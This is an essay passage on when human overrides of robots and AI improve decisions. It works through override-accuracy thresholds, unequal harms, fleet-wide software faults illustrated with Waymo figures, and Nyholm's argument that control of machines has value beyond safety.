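Overrides help only if more than half of the overridden decisions were wrong. In the hotel experiment, people working with the AI got four fewer reviews right per hundred than the AI did alone. Because each review was either fake or real, their changes must have spoiled four more answers per hundred reviews than they corrected.

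In Millar and Kerr's figures, the robot is right 90% of the time and the doctor 70%. If their errors are independent, they will disagree in an average of 34 out of 100 yes-or-no cases. The robot will be right in 27 of these and the doctor in 7, so a doctor who overrides the robot at every disagreement lowers the number of right decisions from 90 to 70.

But suppose she is very sure of herself in 8 of the 34 cases, and right in 6 of those. If she overrides only those 8, she corrects 6 decisions and spoils 2, so the total rises to 94, even though she is still a worse judge than the robot overall. If her strong objections have been right this often for years, the hospital has evidence that her success isn't luck and that it should let her override the robot when she is very sure. Millar and Kerr are right to oppose a general power to override expert robots, but their appeal to evidence supports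 a limited one.

Better machines make it harder to qualify for that power. If a pharmacist overrides 80 per cent of a robot's wrong decisions, she must leave almost all of its right ones alone:

| The robot's error rate | Share of right decisions she can override before she does more harm than good |
|---|---|
| 10% | 8.9% |
| 1% | 0.8% |
| 0.1% | 0.08% |

When its staff override a machine, a hospital can check the decision only if it later learns whether the staff or the machine was right. A blood test, for example, may show whether a dose was too low. But when a bank rejects an applicant whom its software would have accepted, nobody finds out whether she would have repaid the loan.

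The rule also changes when there are more than two options, because the person may replace one wrong answer with another. Her overrides then help if, in the cases she changes, she is right more often than the machine, which can be true even if most of her answers in those cases are wrong.

### Rare disasters

The threshold of one half assumes that both mistakes do equal harm. If a missed error costs *L* and a needless override costs *C*, overriding helps when

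q > C ÷ (C + L)

Suppose holding a correct dose delays it by 20 minutes, and releasing a wrong dose does 99 times as much harm on average as that delay. Holding doses is then worthwhile if more than 1 per cent of the held doses are wrong. The pharmacist might need to be right more than half the time to justify changing a dose. The hospital could therefore let her hold any dose but require a second opinion before she changes one.

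Unequal harm also affects which of the two is better in the first place. Here are some invented figures for a million doses:

| | Minor errors (harm of 1 each) | Disasters (harm of 1,000 each) | Total harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pharmacists | 5,000 | 0 | 5,000 |
| Robot | 990 | 10 | 10,990 |

The robot makes a fifth as many errors but does more than twice as much harm. A trial of 10,000 doses would probably not reveal this, because it would have about a 90 per cent chance of containing no disaster. Without a disaster, the robot would look five times as safe as the pharmacists. Millar and Kerr's test of better results on average is sound only if the average counts harm rather than errors and the trial is long enough to include the worst errors.

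Driverless cars already do better than people on one measure of safety. EVwire reports Waymo's claim that its taxis had 94 per cent fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers would have had over more than 220 million miles, or about 3 instead of 48. Deaths are too rare for a reliable comparison, because at the American rate of roughly 1.2 road deaths per 100 million miles, human drivers would cause only two or three over that distance.

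### Errors that a whole fleet shares

Human drivers mostly make their mistakes separately, but cars that run the same software can all fail on the same evening.

Suppose a city's taxi drivers cause 10 serious crashes a year. Driverless taxis would cause 2, but each year there is a 1 per cent chance that a faulty update causes 300 more in one night. The expected number is 2 + 0.01 × 300 = 5 a year, half as many as the human drivers cause.

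But the city's ambulances can handle only 20 crashes at once. If the delay makes each of the other 280 crashes four times as harmful, the bad night does as much harm as 1,140 ordinary crashes (20 + 4 × 280). The expected harm from the driverless taxis then equals that of 13.4 ordinary crashes a year, which is more than the human drivers cause. The company could reduce this risk by installing each update on a few cars first.

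Because the cars share software, a company can also correct them all at once, which nobody can do with human drivers. The correction doesn't always work the first time. Waymo recalled its software in December 2025 because its taxis had driven past stopped school buses. Austin's school district said the taxis had kept doing this after an earlier update meant to fix it.

Shared faults are also a reason to let some people override a machine even if their overrides are usually wrong. Suppose a pharmacist overrides ten of a robot's doses on an ordinary day and is right about two. On the day of a faulty update, she overrides 500 and is right about 480. A manager who looked only at ordinary days would take away her power to override, and she would then be unable to correct those 480 doses. He could instead stop the robot when disagreements rise suddenly and keep it stopped until somebody has checked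 it.

### Why control is worth having

If a machine is still better after all these corrections, people need some other reason to keep the decision. Nyholm (2022) points out in *A new control problem?* that writers on AI usually value control as a means to safety. On that view, people have no reason to keep control that makes them less safe. Nyholm's example, from the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, is a self-driving car that causes a crash by stopping on a motorway as soon as its passenger tells it to.

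Nyholm thinks some control is also valuable for its own sake. Many philosophers have regarded self-control as a virtue or part of a person's dignity. If we treat the machines we use as extensions of our own agency, controlling them could be a kind of self-control. A hospital that loses control of its robot would then have failed in a similar way to a person who gets drunk and loses control of a car. Controlling another adult, by contrast, is usually wrong. Nyholm finds something distasteful in wanting complete control over a robot that looks and acts like a person, even if the robot has no mind, because it would represent complete control over a person.

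The value of controlling one's own life is a good reason for people to keep decisions about it. Someone may want to choose her own career even if software would choose one that made her happier. This is a much weaker reason for a doctor to keep decisions about a patient's treatment, because the patient is the one harmed if the doctor chooses worse than a machine would.

Nyholm also divides control into several parts, including understanding a machine, monitoring it, intervening in what it does, and being able to change or stop it. People can give up one part and keep the others. The hospital could stop its pharmacists from changing individual doses, where their changes do more harm than good. It could still decide which patients come first, measure the robot's mistakes, and replace the robot if those mistakes become too serious.
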